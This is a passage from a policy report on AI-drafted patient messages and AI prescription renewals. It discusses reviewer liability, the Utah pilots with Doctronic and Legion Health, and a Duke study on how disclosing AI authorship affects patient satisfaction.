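Blaming the reviewer makes sense in the first version and could improve later reviews. In the second, it would mostly make reviewers afraid of reviewing messages. They might respond by telling every patient to go to an emergency department, which protects the reviewer but sends many people there unnecessarily.

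Liability could also discourage health systems from measuring their own errors. If a clinic plants test errors and finds that its reviewers catch only a third, a patient's lawyer may try to use the result to prove that the clinic knew its review was weak. The clinic can avoid that risk by not running the test. Lawmakers could fix this by keeping test results out of lawsuits if the clinic acts on them, though patients would then lose useful evidence.

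### Liability in the Utah pilots

When an AI renews a prescription alone, no clinician has approved it. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes an analysis of the Doctronic pilot by Michelle Mello, the Stanford scholar who warned about scope creep. Mello welcomes safeguards such as the early physician review but questions who is accountable for errors, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system.

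Utah hasn't given the companies immunity. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the state's agreement with Legion Health waives certain licensing enforcement but no liability or legal remedies if a patient is harmed, so an injured patient can still sue. A company with a disclaimer like Doctronic's could argue that the patient agreed to it, and a court would have to decide whether to enforce it.

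The patient would also need evidence that the system was at fault. Mello's analysis found little pre-launch evidence of how well the system performed and, as of March 2026, no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. Utah has since published early results and begun an independent review, which should help.

The disclaimer matters more as physicians review less. While physicians approve every renewal, a patient harmed by a bad renewal can hold the physician to the ordinary standard of care. Once the AI acts first, a physician may never see the case. Utah could require companies to accept written responsibility for the AI's decisions before letting them reduce review.

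### How patients react to AI replies

Utah requires that patients be told when they are dealing with an AI, but a patient in California may never learn that AI drafted a message if a clinician reviewed it. The best-known experiment on such disclosure, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), comes from Duke University's health system. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues showed more than 1,400 members of a patient advisory group replies to invented messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. They varied whether AI or a person had written the reply, and what they told readers about its author.

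Readers rated the AI's replies about 0.3 points higher on a five-point satisfaction scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by only about 0.1 points, and at least three-quarters were satisfied whatever the researchers told them. Health systems therefore have little reason to fear that disclosing AI use will drive patients away. But these were volunteers reading about somebody else's symptoms, and a patient waiting for news about a tumour might react more strongly.

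The experiment measured satisfaction, so it can't show whether a label helps patients notice an error that the reviewer missed. There seems to be no good test of that. A general label probably helps very little, because it is the same on sound and dangerous replies. With 67 harmful replies in 10,000, if the label prompted a random 2% of patients to phone the clinic, staff would take 200 calls, one or two of them from patients who had received a harmful reply.

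A line saying that a doctor has "reviewed and edited" the reply, like San Diego's default, could make patients less likely to question it. If the doctor only skimmed the draft, the line also misleads patients about how much it was checked.

Patients know things that the reviewer may not. Daniel knows that he takes warfarin, even if another hospital prescribed it, and Ruth knows whether she can breathe normally. A notice that AI helped write the reply doesn't help either of them see which fact matters. "Don't take ibuprofen if you are on a blood thinner" would be more useful to Daniel, and "Call 911 if your lips or tongue are swelling or you have trouble breathing" would be more useful to Ruth, but someone has to think of those warnings before the reply goes out.
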